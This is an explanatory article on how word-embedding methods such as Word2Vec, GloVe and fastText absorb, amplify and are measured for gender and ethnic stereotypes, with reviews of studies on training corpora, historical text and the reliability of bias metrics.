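Suppose a corpus has a million word pairs, and "nurse" is in 1,000 of them. "Nurse" appears 60 times near "he" and 60 times near "she", but "he" is three times as frequent as "she" overall.

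| | she | he |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs containing the pronoun | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Pairs with "nurse" | 60 | 60 |
| Pairs with "nurse" expected by chance | 10 | 30 |
| PMI with "nurse" | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The raw counts are equal, but the PMI with "she" is higher by ln 3, about 1.10, so the vector for "nurse" is closer to "she". The shift of log k is the same in both columns, so it cancels out.

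This is a reasonable correction for frequency. Without it, nearly every word would lean towards "he" simply because "he" is more common. "Nurse" accounts for 0.6 per cent of the pairs with "she" and 0.2 per cent of those with "he", so there is a real association in the text. But the correction also means that writers can mention male and female nurses equally often and still produce a female association, if they write more about men in general. "Nurse" would have to appear 180 times near "he" for the two PMI values to match.

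The size of the gap depends on how the program draws its random words. As Levy and Goldberg noted, Word2Vec raises each word's count to the power of 3/4 before drawing, so it draws common words less often than their frequency would suggest. It then draws "he" as a false neighbour 2.3 times as often as "she" instead of three times, and the gap falls from 1.10 to 0.82. Bojanowski and colleagues used the square root of the counts in their fastText experiments, which would reduce the gap to 0.55.

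These settings shift every word's balance between "he" and "she" by the same amount. They can therefore move the neutral point, but if the fit were exact, they wouldn't change whether "nurse" leans more female than "plumber".

### GloVe and the logarithm of the counts

GloVe gets to a similar result by a different route. Pennington and colleagues began with ratios of probabilities, as in their comparison of "ice" and "steam". They wanted the difference between two word vectors to reproduce the logarithm of such a ratio. For the two pronouns, this means:

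(w_she − w_he) · c_nurse = log [P(nurse | she) / P(nurse | he)]

In the example, the right-hand side is log(0.006 / 0.002), which is again ln 3. The left-hand side contains the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he", which researchers also use to measure gender bias. GloVe was designed to make such differences capture meaning, and the formula applies to "nurse" in the same way as to "queen".

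From this requirement they derived a weighted least-squares loss:

J = Σ f(X_ij) × (w_i · c_j + b_i + b̃_j − log X_ij)², summed over all pairs of words i and j

X_ij is the number of times word j appears near word i, and b_i and b̃_j are bias terms. A bias term is a single adjustable number attached to each word and has nothing to do with prejudice. The weight f(X) is (X / 100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 for counts of 100 or more. A pair that occurs 60 times has a weight of 0.68, and one that occurs once has a weight of 0.03.

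The bias terms determine whether GloVe corrects for the frequency of "he". Both counts in the example are 60, so GloVe's target is log 60 for both pronouns. If the bias term for "he" is 1.10 higher than the one for "she", the dot product of "nurse" with "she" has to be 1.10 higher than with "he", which matches Word2Vec's result. If the two bias terms are equal, the dot products are also equal, and "nurse" doesn't lean toward either pronoun.

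"He" has higher counts with most words, and a higher bias term is the simplest way to fit all those counts, although the loss does not force bias terms to match word frequencies. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* cites a conjecture that the learned bias terms are close to the logarithms of the word counts, in which case the two methods would agree. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) also relates both methods to the PMI table.

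### fastText, names and gendered endings

The fastText loss is the same as skip-gram's, except that the dot product becomes a sum over the word's pieces:

score(w, c) = Σ z_g · c, summed over every piece g of the word w

Here z_g is the vector of one piece, either a run of three to six characters or the whole word. Words with similar spellings share pieces, so training on one changes the others. When "actress" appears near "she", the program adjusts the vector for the ending "tress", which "waitress" and "mattress" also contain. The pieces that "mattress" doesn't share with the other two words can offset the effect on it.

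In Spanish, "enfermera" (a female nurse) has 30 such pieces besides the whole word, and 22 of them also occur in "enfermero" (a male nurse). The shared pieces make the two words' vectors more similar, so any difference in gender must come from the pieces that include the last letter and from the whole-word vectors.

Names can affect one another in the same way. "Lakisha" and "Tanisha" share the ending "isha", so the text about one name can influence the vector of the other. A name that never appears in the corpus gets its vector entirely from pieces like "isha", so it could acquire a stereotype from more common names with similar spellings.

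The strength of this effect is unclear because Bojanowski and colleagues tested word similarity and analogies, not stereotypes. Their results suggest that word pieces capture grammar better than meaning. In German, adding the pieces raised accuracy on grammatical analogies from 44.5 to 56.4 per cent but lowered accuracy on analogies about meaning from 66.5 to 62.3 per cent. The effect may therefore be stronger for gendered endings than for names. Neither effect arises in the English files trained without word pieces.

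### Association through shared neighbours

The PMI formula describes the match between one word's main vector and another word's neighbour vector. Bias tests usually compare two main vectors, such as those of "nurse" and "woman". Two main vectors can be close only because the words share neighbours, as with "tea" and "coffee". This is called second-order association, to distinguish it from direct co-occurrence, which is first-order.

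Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" is many times more frequent than "male quarterback". Counting only these phrases would make nurses appear more male than quarterbacks. Writers tend to mention what is unusual and leave common assumptions unsaid, which researchers call reporting bias.

Word vectors can avoid this problem because they reflect all of a word's neighbours. Suppose that each vector has three numbers, for the word's association with "maternity", "dress" and "male". Let "nurse" be (2, 1, 1), "woman" (1, 2, −1) and "man" (−1, −1, 2). The last number for "nurse" is positive because of the phrase "male nurse". The cosine similarity is still higher between "nurse" and "woman" (0.50) than between "nurse" and "man" (−0.17), because the other two neighbours outweigh the phrase.

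Levy and Goldberg thought it intuitive that words with similar neighbours should get similar vectors, but they knew of no formal proof for skip-gram. GloVe's published files mix the two kinds of association because Pennington and colleagues added each word's main and neighbour vectors together. Comparing two of these sums therefore means comparing main vectors with neighbour vectors as well as main vectors with each other.

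Experiments suggest that word vectors can capture the relationship between two words without direct co-occurrence. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) built vectors from co-occurrence counts in Wikipedia and tested them on 13 families of analogies. They then erased the co-occurrences between the two words of every pair in a family, such as a singular noun and its plural, and accuracy hardly fell. Earlier researchers got a similar result when they removed sentences that contained pairs such as "king" and "queen" from the training text.

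To explain this, Korchinski and colleagues proposed a model in which each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, and each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently. Eight attributes give 256 possible words and 65,536 entries in the co-occurrence table. Erasing every direct pairing of words that differ only in gender removes 256 entries, or 0.4 per cent. The remaining entries still reflect the effect of gender, and they are enough to recover the gender direction.

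The model deals with clear-cut attributes, and "nurse" is not feminine by definition. But if "nurse" appears near many of the same words as terms that are, training can't distinguish it from them on that basis. This also suggests that removing every sentence with both "she" and "nurse" would leave much of the association in place.

### What survives in 300 numbers

The PMI formula is exact only if the vectors are long enough to fit every entry in the table separately, but in practice they are much too short. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia corpus had a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so the full table would have about 36 billion entries. Two sets of 300-number vectors contain about 114 million numbers, or one for every 316 entries. Training has to compress the table, so it can't fit the entry for "nurse" and "she" independently of the others.

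The loss of accuracy can be considerable. Levy and Goldberg found that, with k = 5, skip-gram's score on its own objective was 39 per cent away from the best possible value with 100 numbers per word, 36 per cent with 500, and 7 per cent with 1,000.

In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) studied which patterns survive the compression. They simplified the skip-gram loss until they could solve it exactly. The simplified model still behaved like Word2Vec, answering 65.1 per cent of a standard set of analogies correctly, compared with 68.0 per cent for Word2Vec. When they compressed the PMI table by ordinary least squares instead, accuracy was only 8.4 per cent. Knowing that Word2Vec approximates PMI is therefore not enough to predict its vectors.

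One reason is that the PMI of two words that never appear together is minus infinity, which distorts an ordinary fit. The simplified model approximates a different quantity:

M = (observed − expected) / [½ × (observed + expected)]

M can't go below −2, so pairs that never occur distort the results less. In the earlier example, M is (60 − 10) / 35 ≈ 1.43 for "nurse" and "she", and (60 − 30) / 45 ≈ 0.67 for "nurse" and "he", so "nurse" is still more strongly associated with "she".

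The simplified model learns one direction at a time, starting with the direction that accounts for the most structure in the table. A direction that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn. On Wikipedia, the first three directions corresponded to biography, government and geography, but the hundredth had no clear meaning. Vectors with fewer numbers contain only the early directions, so using them has the same effect as stopping training early.

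Karkada and colleagues found that differences between paired words, such as "man" minus "woman", mostly combine a few of the strongest directions in this sequence, so gender doesn't have a direction of its own. As the vectors get longer, the shared difference first becomes clearer, and then noise from weaker directions starts to obscure it.

This helps explain how stereotypes can survive the compression. A chance pairing of two words affects one entry in the table and is easily lost. Gender affects the neighbours of thousands of words, so training is likely to preserve it, along with the gender associations of any occupations whose neighbours follow the same pattern. But Karkada and colleagues didn't measure stereotypes or test GloVe. Their theory also assumes that each word has the same vector whether it is the word in question or a neighbour.

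### Window size and weighting

The window, the distance within which two words count as neighbours, affects which evidence of gender shapes the vectors. In "She trained in Leeds and became a nurse", the pronoun is seven words away from the occupation. A window of five words leaves out this pair, while GloVe's usual window of ten includes it. In "male nurse" the words are next to each other, so any window includes them.

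Both methods also give closer neighbours more weight. GloVe counts a pair that is d words apart as 1/d of a co-occurrence, so the sentence about Leeds adds one seventh. Skip-gram draws a window size at random for each word, from 1 up to the maximum, as *Matrix Factorization using Window Sampling and Negative Sampling for Improved Word Representations* (2016) describes. With a maximum of five, it always includes adjacent words but includes words five places away only one time in five.

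Pennington and colleagues found that small context windows worked better for grammatical analogies, while larger ones captured more meaning. They also found little benefit from making the vectors longer than about 200 numbers. They measured accuracy, not stereotypes, so we can only guess that a larger window would strengthen the link between occupations and distant pronouns.

In both methods, an error on a frequent word pair adds more to the loss than an error on a rare one. This weighting affects uncommon words most. The vectors for rare names and occupations are therefore less precise, and some may lean toward one group by chance.

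Settings like these can matter as much as the choice of method. *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, 2015) found that these settings accounted for much of the apparent advantage of newer methods over older count-based ones. A difference in bias between a Word2Vec file and a GloVe file could likewise come from the settings.

### Does training amplify the stereotypes?

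If vectors only reproduced the direct associations in the corpus, a word would be exactly as gendered in the vectors as in the text. Kawin Ethayarajh, David Duvenaud and Graeme Hirst, in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, tested this with skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia. For a male word x and a female word y, such as "he" and "she", they measured how far a word's vector w extends along the line between them:

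score in the vectors = w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

The symbol ‖x − y‖ is the length of the difference between the two vectors. They then used the PMI formula to calculate what the score would be if the vectors reproduced the corpus perfectly:

score in the corpus = log [p(w | x) / p(w | y)] / √(−csPMI(x, y) − 1)

The numerator is the same log ratio as in the "nurse" example, where it would be −1.10. The denominator adjusts for how closely x and y are associated, with csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y). The researchers averaged both scores over the ten pairs of gendered words that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used. Negative scores are female:

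| Word | Corpus | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| queen | −0.365 | −0.826 |

"Nurse" was more than five times as female in the vectors as in the corpus. "Architect" leaned slightly female in the corpus and male in the vectors, while "doctor" moved closer to neutral. The averages, which ignore whether a word leans male or female, show which kinds of word changed:

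| Group | Corpus | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 68 stereotyped words, such as "nurse" | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words with a gender by definition, such as "queen" | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 200 neutral words, such as "speed" | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The increases in the first two groups were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the small change in the neutral words was not (p = 0.84). Training therefore amplified the gender associations of words that were already strongly associated with women or men, without making the vocabulary as a whole more gendered.

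Ethayarajh and colleagues attributed this to second-order association. The vector for "nurse" moves closer to those of female words because "nurse" shares neighbours with them as well as co-occurring with them directly, and compression into short vectors gives the shared neighbours more influence. A neutral word such as "speed" has no such set of gendered neighbours.

The comparison relies on two estimated constants, and errors in them could have put the corpus and vector scores on different scales. This probably does not explain the result, because a scale mismatch should have inflated the neutral words' scores too.

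The choice of words is a bigger concern. The stereotyped words came from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues generated from the Google News vectors, so they were chosen partly because they already looked strongly gendered in another set of Word2Vec vectors. The average increase may therefore be larger than it would be for stereotyped words chosen another way.

Whether the vectors amplify a stereotype also depends on what counts as part of the text's content. The corpus score includes only direct co-occurrences with the ten word pairs. If shared neighbours also count, the vectors may reflect a stereotype that was already in the text and that direct counts underestimate. Either way, a program that uses them gets a vector for "nurse" that is much more female than the word's direct co-occurrences would suggest.

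The same test is harder to run on GloVe, because the expected score would depend on the learned bias terms as well as on the corpus.

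## How much comes from the text that was chosen?

The choice of text strongly affects which stereotypes a set of word vectors contains. When researchers deleted 1,000 carefully chosen articles from a corpus of 1.4 million, GloVe's association between men and science reversed. The training method matters too. Among vectors trained on Wikipedia, European American names are closer to pleasant words than African American names are in GloVe, but not in Word2Vec or fastText.

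### What the corpora contain

Google's project page describes the text behind the Google News file only as part of a Google News dataset. It doesn't list the newspapers or the years, so outsiders can't check how much of the text is about topics such as sport or crime. Research on news in general suggests a gender slant. *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains* (Chaloner and Maldonado, 2019) cites studies showing that women were a third of full-time journalists, and that news about women focused more on family, personality and appearance, while news about men concentrated on their experience and accomplishments.

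Gigaword, the newswire collection used in several GloVe files, contains articles from 1994 to 2010, drawn from four to seven international news outlets depending on the year. Carlson and colleagues added a second copy of Gigaword to the text for their 2024 Wikipedia and Gigaword file, and the two copies make up about 74 per cent of that text. Most of the text behind the 2024 file is therefore news from 2010 or earlier.

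Wikipedia is written in a neutral style, but it has far fewer biographies of women than of men. Common Crawl, a copy of a large part of the web, includes pornography and abuse, which probably explains the pornographic terms and sexual insults among the female words in the 840-billion-token GloVe file. The Twitter file, like the Stanford group's other early files, is poorly documented. The download list gives the number of tweets but not their dates.

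The 2024 Dolma file is better documented. Its 218 billion tokens came from these sources:

| Source | Tokens | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 87.2 billion | 40% |
| C4, another collection of web pages | 60 billion | 27% |
| Reddit | 68.9 billion | 32% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 2.3 billion | 1% |

Carlson and colleagues used all the Reddit text in Dolma but only 5 per cent of its Common Crawl pages. That choice gave Reddit a large share of the training text, and gave its users much more influence on these vectors than they would have had in a random sample of Dolma.

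### Tracing a bias to particular articles

One article's contribution to a bias can be measured by deleting it, retraining the vectors and comparing the scores, but doing this for every article in a large newspaper archive would take more than a million training runs. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) worked out a shortcut for GloVe in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*. They trained vectors on 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, and on 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia. Their main test was the WEAT that compares science and arts words with male and female terms. In the *New York Times* vectors, male terms were closer to science words, with an effect size (d) of 1.14.

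The shortcut has four steps:

1. Train GloVe on the whole corpus and calculate d.
2. Subtract one article's co-occurrences from the table of counts.
3. Estimate how this would change the vectors of the test words that appear in the article.
4. Calculate d again. The difference is the article's contribution to the bias.

The third step uses influence functions, a statistical technique for estimating how a fitted model would change if part of its data changed:

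new w ≈ w − H⁻¹ × [∇L(counts without the article) − ∇L(counts with the article)]

Here w is the word's vector and L is the part of GloVe's loss that involves it. The gradient, ∇L, gives the direction and rate at which the loss increases fastest as the vector changes. It is zero at the end of training, but removing an article changes the co-occurrence counts and so changes the gradient. H measures how sharply the loss rises as the vector moves away from its trained position, so the vector moves less when H is large. Brunet and colleagues treated the neighbour vectors and bias terms as fixed so they could solve for each word separately.

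They then checked the estimates by retraining. Removing a single article has too small an effect to detect, because d varies between training runs even on identical text. They therefore removed the articles with the largest estimated effects in groups, from 100 to 10,000 at a time for the *New York Times*, and trained five new sets of vectors after each removal. The estimated and actual scores agreed very closely, and a straight-line relationship between them accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation (r² ≥ 0.985). When the association reversed, the estimates understated the change.

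Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, 0.07 per cent of the corpus, was enough to reverse it. Across both corpora and two WEAT tests, removing targeted sets of articles changed the score significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for random sets. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to GloVe's bias also reduced the effect size d in Word2Vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11, with no significant loss of accuracy on analogies.

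Most of the influential articles covered subjects one would expect. Many of those that increased the bias described male scientists and engineers, such as an obituary of the astronomer Kaj Aage Strand. Many of those that reduced it included interviews with female doctors or scientists, and one was about unequal pay and recognition for women in astronomy. But some influential articles contained only synonyms of the science or arts words in the test, not the words themselves.

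This fits the explanation that word vectors reflect shared neighbours as well as direct co-occurrence. To see how much direct co-occurrence alone would reveal, Brunet and colleagues also picked articles by their effect on a simple table of PMI values. The table shows how much d fell in Simple English Wikipedia after each removal. A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the association reversed:

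| Articles removed | Chosen with influence functions | Chosen with the PMI table |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 4% |
| 30 | 57% | 23% |
| 100 | 147% | 50% |
| 300 | 187% | 67% |

Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their lists. In the formula, H is small for a rare word because it has few co-occurrences, so a handful of articles can move its vector a long way. As d averages over only eight words in each list, a few rare words can change the result. The experiment therefore does not show that 0.07 per cent of the *New York Times* contains all of its gender stereotypes. It is strong evidence that the text determines the score, but it also shows that someone could manipulate the score without changing much of the text.

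### Comparing corpora and methods

Lauscher and Glavaš ran the original WEAT tests on several kinds of text and several training methods. The table shows some of the effect sizes from Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, with an asterisk for results that were not statistically significant:

| Test | GloVe, Wikipedia | GloVe, Common Crawl | GloVe, tweets | Word2Vec (CBOW), Wikipedia | fastText, Wikipedia |
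|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Instruments and weapons | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| European American and African American names (three tests) | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 1.1 to 1.2 | −0.4 to −0.3* | −0.2 to −0.1* |
| Men with careers, women with family | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Men with mathematics, women with the arts | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.2* | 1.3 | 1.3 |
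| Young and old names | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.8* | 0.1* | −0.6* |

Wikipedia and Common Crawl gave similar results in GloVe, although one is an edited encyclopedia and the other a mixture of web pages. The tweets gave weaker results, which surprised the researchers. The harmless associations with flowers and musical instruments were weaker too, so the results don't necessarily mean that Twitter users are less prejudiced. Chaloner and Maldonado suggested that unusual spellings and hashtags spread a word's meaning over several vectors, which would weaken every association in the test.

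The last two columns show how much the method can matter. Word2Vec and fastText agreed with GloVe on careers and mathematics but found no significant racial or age association in the names. Lauscher and Glavaš thought that fastText's word pieces might make it more resistant to bias, but CBOW gave the same result without them. Caliskan and colleagues found the racial association in the Google News file, so Word2Vec can learn it from other text. These names may be too rare in Wikipedia for some methods to give them informative vectors.

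Chaloner and Maldonado compared four published or newly trained sets of vectors on five gender tests. In the Google News vectors, all five stereotypes were statistically significant. In vectors trained on 400 million tweets, only the link between men and careers was significant. The sets differed in their training methods or settings as well as their text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

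They concluded that vectors trained on biomedical articles had the least gender bias, but this is doubtful. With a narrow context window, d for mathematics and the arts was −1.40, a stronger association than the 1.02 in Google News but in the opposite direction. They tested only for the usual stereotype, so they didn't count the reversal as bias. The word list is also unsuitable for biomedical articles, because "novel" usually means "new" there.

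The most useful case is GAP, a small corpus that Google researchers made from Wikipedia by sampling equal numbers of male and female pronouns. Vectors trained on it still linked men with careers and women with family (d = 1.44). GAP's vocabulary was missing many words from the other tests, but only one career word and one family word from this test. Equal numbers of "he" and "she" therefore don't guarantee equal associations, since the words around the pronouns can still differ.

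In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019) trained separate Word2Vec vectors on English tweets from each of 99 countries, each US state and Washington, DC. They compared the gender associations of word lists with official statistics. In countries where words about government leaned more female, women tended to have more political power (r² = 0.28). In US states where words such as "dangerous" and "toxic" leaned more female, women tended to earn less relative to men (r² = 0.51).

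For three of the US statistics, Friedman and colleagues repeated the analysis with skip-gram, CBOW, GloVe and fastText. Each relationship had the same direction in all four, but its strength varied. For threatening words and pay, r² ranged from 0.30 in GloVe to 0.61 in skip-gram. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers selected the best-fitting words from each list using the same places they then used to test them.

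### A century of text

If vectors reflect the text they are trained on, vectors trained on older text should contain older stereotypes. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) tested this with nine sets of Word2Vec vectors, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. Other researchers had trained these vectors on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English, a collection that balances different kinds of writing.

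The team averaged the vectors of words for men, such as "he" and "father", and did the same for women. For each occupation or adjective m, they then compared the distances to the two averages:

bias = ‖m − men‖ − ‖m − women‖

A positive score means the word is closer to the words for women. They first tried the measure on the Google News file, where it had an r² of 0.499 (a correlation of about 0.71) with the relative percentage of women in each occupation in 2015. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a later review, gives the correlation as 0.50, apparently by reporting r² as r.

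The historical vectors also tracked employment, though less closely. The relationship was statistically significant in every decade, with an r² of at least 0.123. On average, occupations leaned towards men throughout the century, but less so from the 1950s to the 1990s, as more women entered them. A given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in any decade. According to the 2017 preprint by Garg and colleagues, a score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce that was about 12 per cent women.

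For adjectives, the largest change between neighbouring decades came between the 1960s and 1970s, at the height of the women's movement in the United States. Words about competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", have slowly become more associated with women since the 1960s. Words about appearance, such as "attractive" and "ugly", showed no significant change.

To study ethnic stereotypes, the researchers used surnames. They compared 20 common Asian surnames, most of them Chinese, with 20 common white ones. They couldn't study Black Americans in this way because many Black and white Americans share the same surnames. These are the five adjectives most closely associated with women (compared with men) and with Asian surnames (compared with white ones):

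| Decade | Women | Asian surnames |
|---|---|---|
| 1910s | charming, placid, delicate, passionate, sweet | irresponsible, envious, barbaric, aggressive, transparent |
| 1950s | delicate, sweet, charming, transparent, placid | disorganized, outrageous, pompous, unstable, effeminate |
| 1990s | maternal, morbid, artificial, physical, caring | inhibited, passive, dissolute, haughty, complacent |

Some of these words have no obvious connection with a stereotype. Garg and colleagues warned against reading much into individual rankings, but the broad change is clearer. Words that portray people as outsiders, such as "barbaric" and "monstrous", moved steadily away from Asian surnames over the century, except around the Second World War. Overall, the associations between adjectives and Asian surnames changed most sharply in the 1960s, when Asian immigration rose after a change in US law, and in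 the 1980s, as a second generation grew up.

Surveys provide an independent check. In 1933, 1951 and 1969, psychologists asked Princeton students which traits they associated with various groups, including Chinese people. The vectors for the corresponding decades matched these answers only weakly (r² = 0.146). Changes in the vectors matched changes in the students' answers between 1933 and 1969 much better (r² = 0.472), but this comparison covers at most 15 traits.

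The same team trained GloVe vectors on *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005. Throughout the period, words related to Islam were closer to words about terrorism than words related to Christianity were. The gap widened after the World Trade Center bombing in 1993 and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. This is good evidence that events in the news can change an association, but it doesn't show whether journalists' attitudes to Muslims also changed.

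### Whose views do the vectors reflect?

These results could mean that word vectors reflect society. The historical evidence supports this for large changes over time, since the vectors moved in line with employment, immigration and opinion surveys. This interpretation is less convincing for a single file of vectors.

Pre-trained files differ greatly in how closely they reflect employment. In their preprint, Garg and colleagues reported an r² of 0.462 for the Google News file, 0.127 for GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl and 0.085 for GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and Gigaword, although all three describe roughly the same society. Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 (an r² of 0.81) with Common Crawl vectors, using different occupations and a different measure. How accurately the vectors appear to reflect employment therefore depends heavily on the researchers' choices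 as well as on the text.

The vectors also seem to reflect people's beliefs about the gender makeup of occupations more closely than the actual makeup. Across occupations that crowd workers had rated as stereotypically male or female, the Google News vectors had an r² of 0.655 with the ratings and 0.452 with the actual share of women. When the vectors linked an occupation more strongly to one gender than its workforce would predict, the crowd workers' ratings usually did too (a correlation of 0.81), so the vectors contain stereotypes that go beyond an accurate record of who does which job.

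Another interpretation is that the vectors reflect who writes and what they consider worth writing about. In the historical vectors, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to words for men. Employment alone would not easily explain this, but it would make sense if writers mostly wrote about men. In the Google News vectors, "secretary" topped the list of occupations that leaned more male than their workforces, probably because newspapers write about secretaries of state and defence far more often than about office secretaries.

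The ethnic associations in that file may have a similar cause. Garg and colleagues found that the ten occupations closest to Asian surnames included "professor", "physicist", "official" and "secretary". They saw the academic occupations as a sign of the American stereotype of Asians as a "model minority". But surnames such as Chen and Li also appear in reports from China, where a "secretary" is often a Communist Party leader. The vectors can't separate these people from Asian Americans. The scores also correlated only weakly with Asian Americans' actual occupations (r² = 0.065).

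Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed...*, tested published fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia for 82 languages and on Common Crawl for 75. The stereotypes linking men with careers, mathematics and science were on average about twice as strong in the languages of OECD countries, which are mostly rich, as in other languages. If the vectors simply mirrored women's opportunities, one would expect these stereotypes to be weaker in the OECD languages. Napp suggested that people in rich, individualistic countries may treat men and women more equally while still thinking of them as more different.

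Vector quality could also contribute, since rich countries' languages tend to have more text online. In Lauscher and Glavaš's comparison of seven languages, the harmless association between musical instruments and pleasant words was weakest in Turkish and Croatian, which had the two smallest Wikipedias. A weak gender association in a small corpus may partly reflect poor vectors.

The choice of text made a considerable difference even within the same language. Across languages, Napp's overall stereotype scores from Wikipedia and Common Crawl correlated at only 0.59. If both sources simply reflected the views of a language's speakers, the scores should agree more closely, although measurement error could also lower the correlation. Many speakers write for neither source, and some write in another language. For example, Friedman and colleagues represented Mauritius with 98,000 tweets in English,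 although most Mauritians speak Creole at home.

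## How far can the measurements be trusted?

The measurements are good enough to show that the public files contain some stereotypes, but a single score can depend on which words the researchers chose, how common those words are, and the geometry of the vectors. When researchers checked for these problems, the link between men and careers held up well. The link between African American names and unpleasant words weakened but did not disappear, and the evidence for the age stereotype is doubtful.

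### The choice of words

In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst showed that a researcher can decide the outcome of a WEAT by choosing the attribute words. They compared "door" with "curtain", two words that have nothing to do with gender:

| Attribute words | d | p-value | WEAT result |
|---|---|---|---|
| masculine, feminine | 2 | 0 | "door" is more male |
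| woman, man | 2 | 0 | "door" is more female |
| girlish, boyish | −2 | 0.5 | inconclusive |

The example is extreme because each target set has only one word. With so few words, d is always 2 or −2 and there are only two ways to divide the words, so a p-value of 0 is meaningless. The tests on the public files are much harder to manipulate because every list had at least six words.

Their other objection also applies to longer lists. Suppose that "door" has the same dot product, 1.2, with "he" and "she", so it leans towards neither. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, and a vector's length depends on how common the word is. If "door" has a length of 1, "he" a length of 4 and "she" a length of 3, the cosines are 0.30 with "he" and 0.40 with "she", so "door" appears female. If "curtain" also has a length of 1 but a dot product of 0.6 with both pronouns,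 its cosines are 0.15 and 0.20. WEAT would then show a gender difference between the two words when there is none.

WEAT is only fair if the two sets of attribute words are about equally common. Ethayarajh and colleagues thought that male and female words usually meet this condition, because most of them come in pairs such as "boy" and "girl". But the pronoun "he" appears 11.8 million times in the English Wikipedia of 2021 and "she" 3.5 million times, according to *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*.

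As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA), the score they used to compare "nurse" in a corpus and in the vectors trained on it:

RIPA = w · b

Here w is the word's vector and b is a vector of length 1 along the gender direction, calculated from pairs such as man–woman. RIPA doesn't divide by the length of each attribute word's vector, so it avoids the problem with "door". Using king–queen instead of man–woman should make little difference, as long as the two pairs' difference vectors are parallel.

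In practice they are only roughly parallel. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) points out that the choice of pairs can change RIPA scores significantly. This limits RIPA's use for first names, since "Latoya" has no natural counterpart among European American names. RIPA also has no significance test. Whether an association could be due to chance depends on how often the words occur together in the corpus, which the vectors alone don't record. Ethayarajh and colleagues made the same criticism of WEAT's p-values.

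Researchers choose seed words to represent a group or an idea. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) traces the origins of 178 lists of seed words from 18 highly cited papers. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier research on bias, and six borrowed lists from the social sciences. Some lists already contained the stereotype they were supposed to detect. For example, a list for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled", and one for domestic work included "mom".

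To test how the choice of word list affects the result, one study trained vectors on book reviews and measured how close six published lists of female words were to unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results for reviews of romances but widely varying ones for reviews of history and biography. Results also varied in the Google News file. This is partly because the lists represent different things. One contains mostly pronouns and words such as "woman", while another contains "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite".

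The gender direction has a similar weakness, because a strong first component doesn't prove that a direction represents the intended idea. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the ten standard gender pairs, so that "she" no longer went with "he", no single component dominated, which supports the original method. But when they shuffled pairs for social class, such as richest–poorest, the first component explained more of the variation than it had with the intended pairs.

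Antoniak and Mimno concluded that seed words are probably unavoidable, and advised researchers to document their lists and compare them with alternatives. Some findings already pass this test, such as Rozado's result for African American names, which held across many word lists. The mathematics and science results are less secure because they rely on nearly the same eight arts words.

### Averages and control words

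WEAT averages each target word's cosines before comparing the groups. In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argued that this hides how much the individual cosines vary. They generated random cosines, with no bias, for two groups of eight words and picked out a case in which the effect size, d, was 1.27. The two groups' individual cosines differed only slightly on one attribute list (95 per cent confidence interval 0.005 to 0.061) and not significantly on the other.

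The researchers chose this example because it was unusual. It shows that a large d can come from a small difference, but not that WEAT's p-values are wrong. The permutation test treats each target word as one observation, so in data without bias it should give a p-value below 0.05 only about 5 per cent of the time.

Manzini and colleagues treated an average cosine of about 0.14 between religious words and stereotypes as a sign of bias. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak added neutral control words to the comparison, and many of them were at least as close to the religious words. They did the same for gender and race, using Google News, GloVe and Reddit vectors. The stereotype words were usually only slightly closer than the controls, and the researchers saw no strong reason to claim systematic bias from such short lists. This seriously weakens the Reddit results, but Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak didn't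 rerun the WEAT name tests.

### Common and rare words

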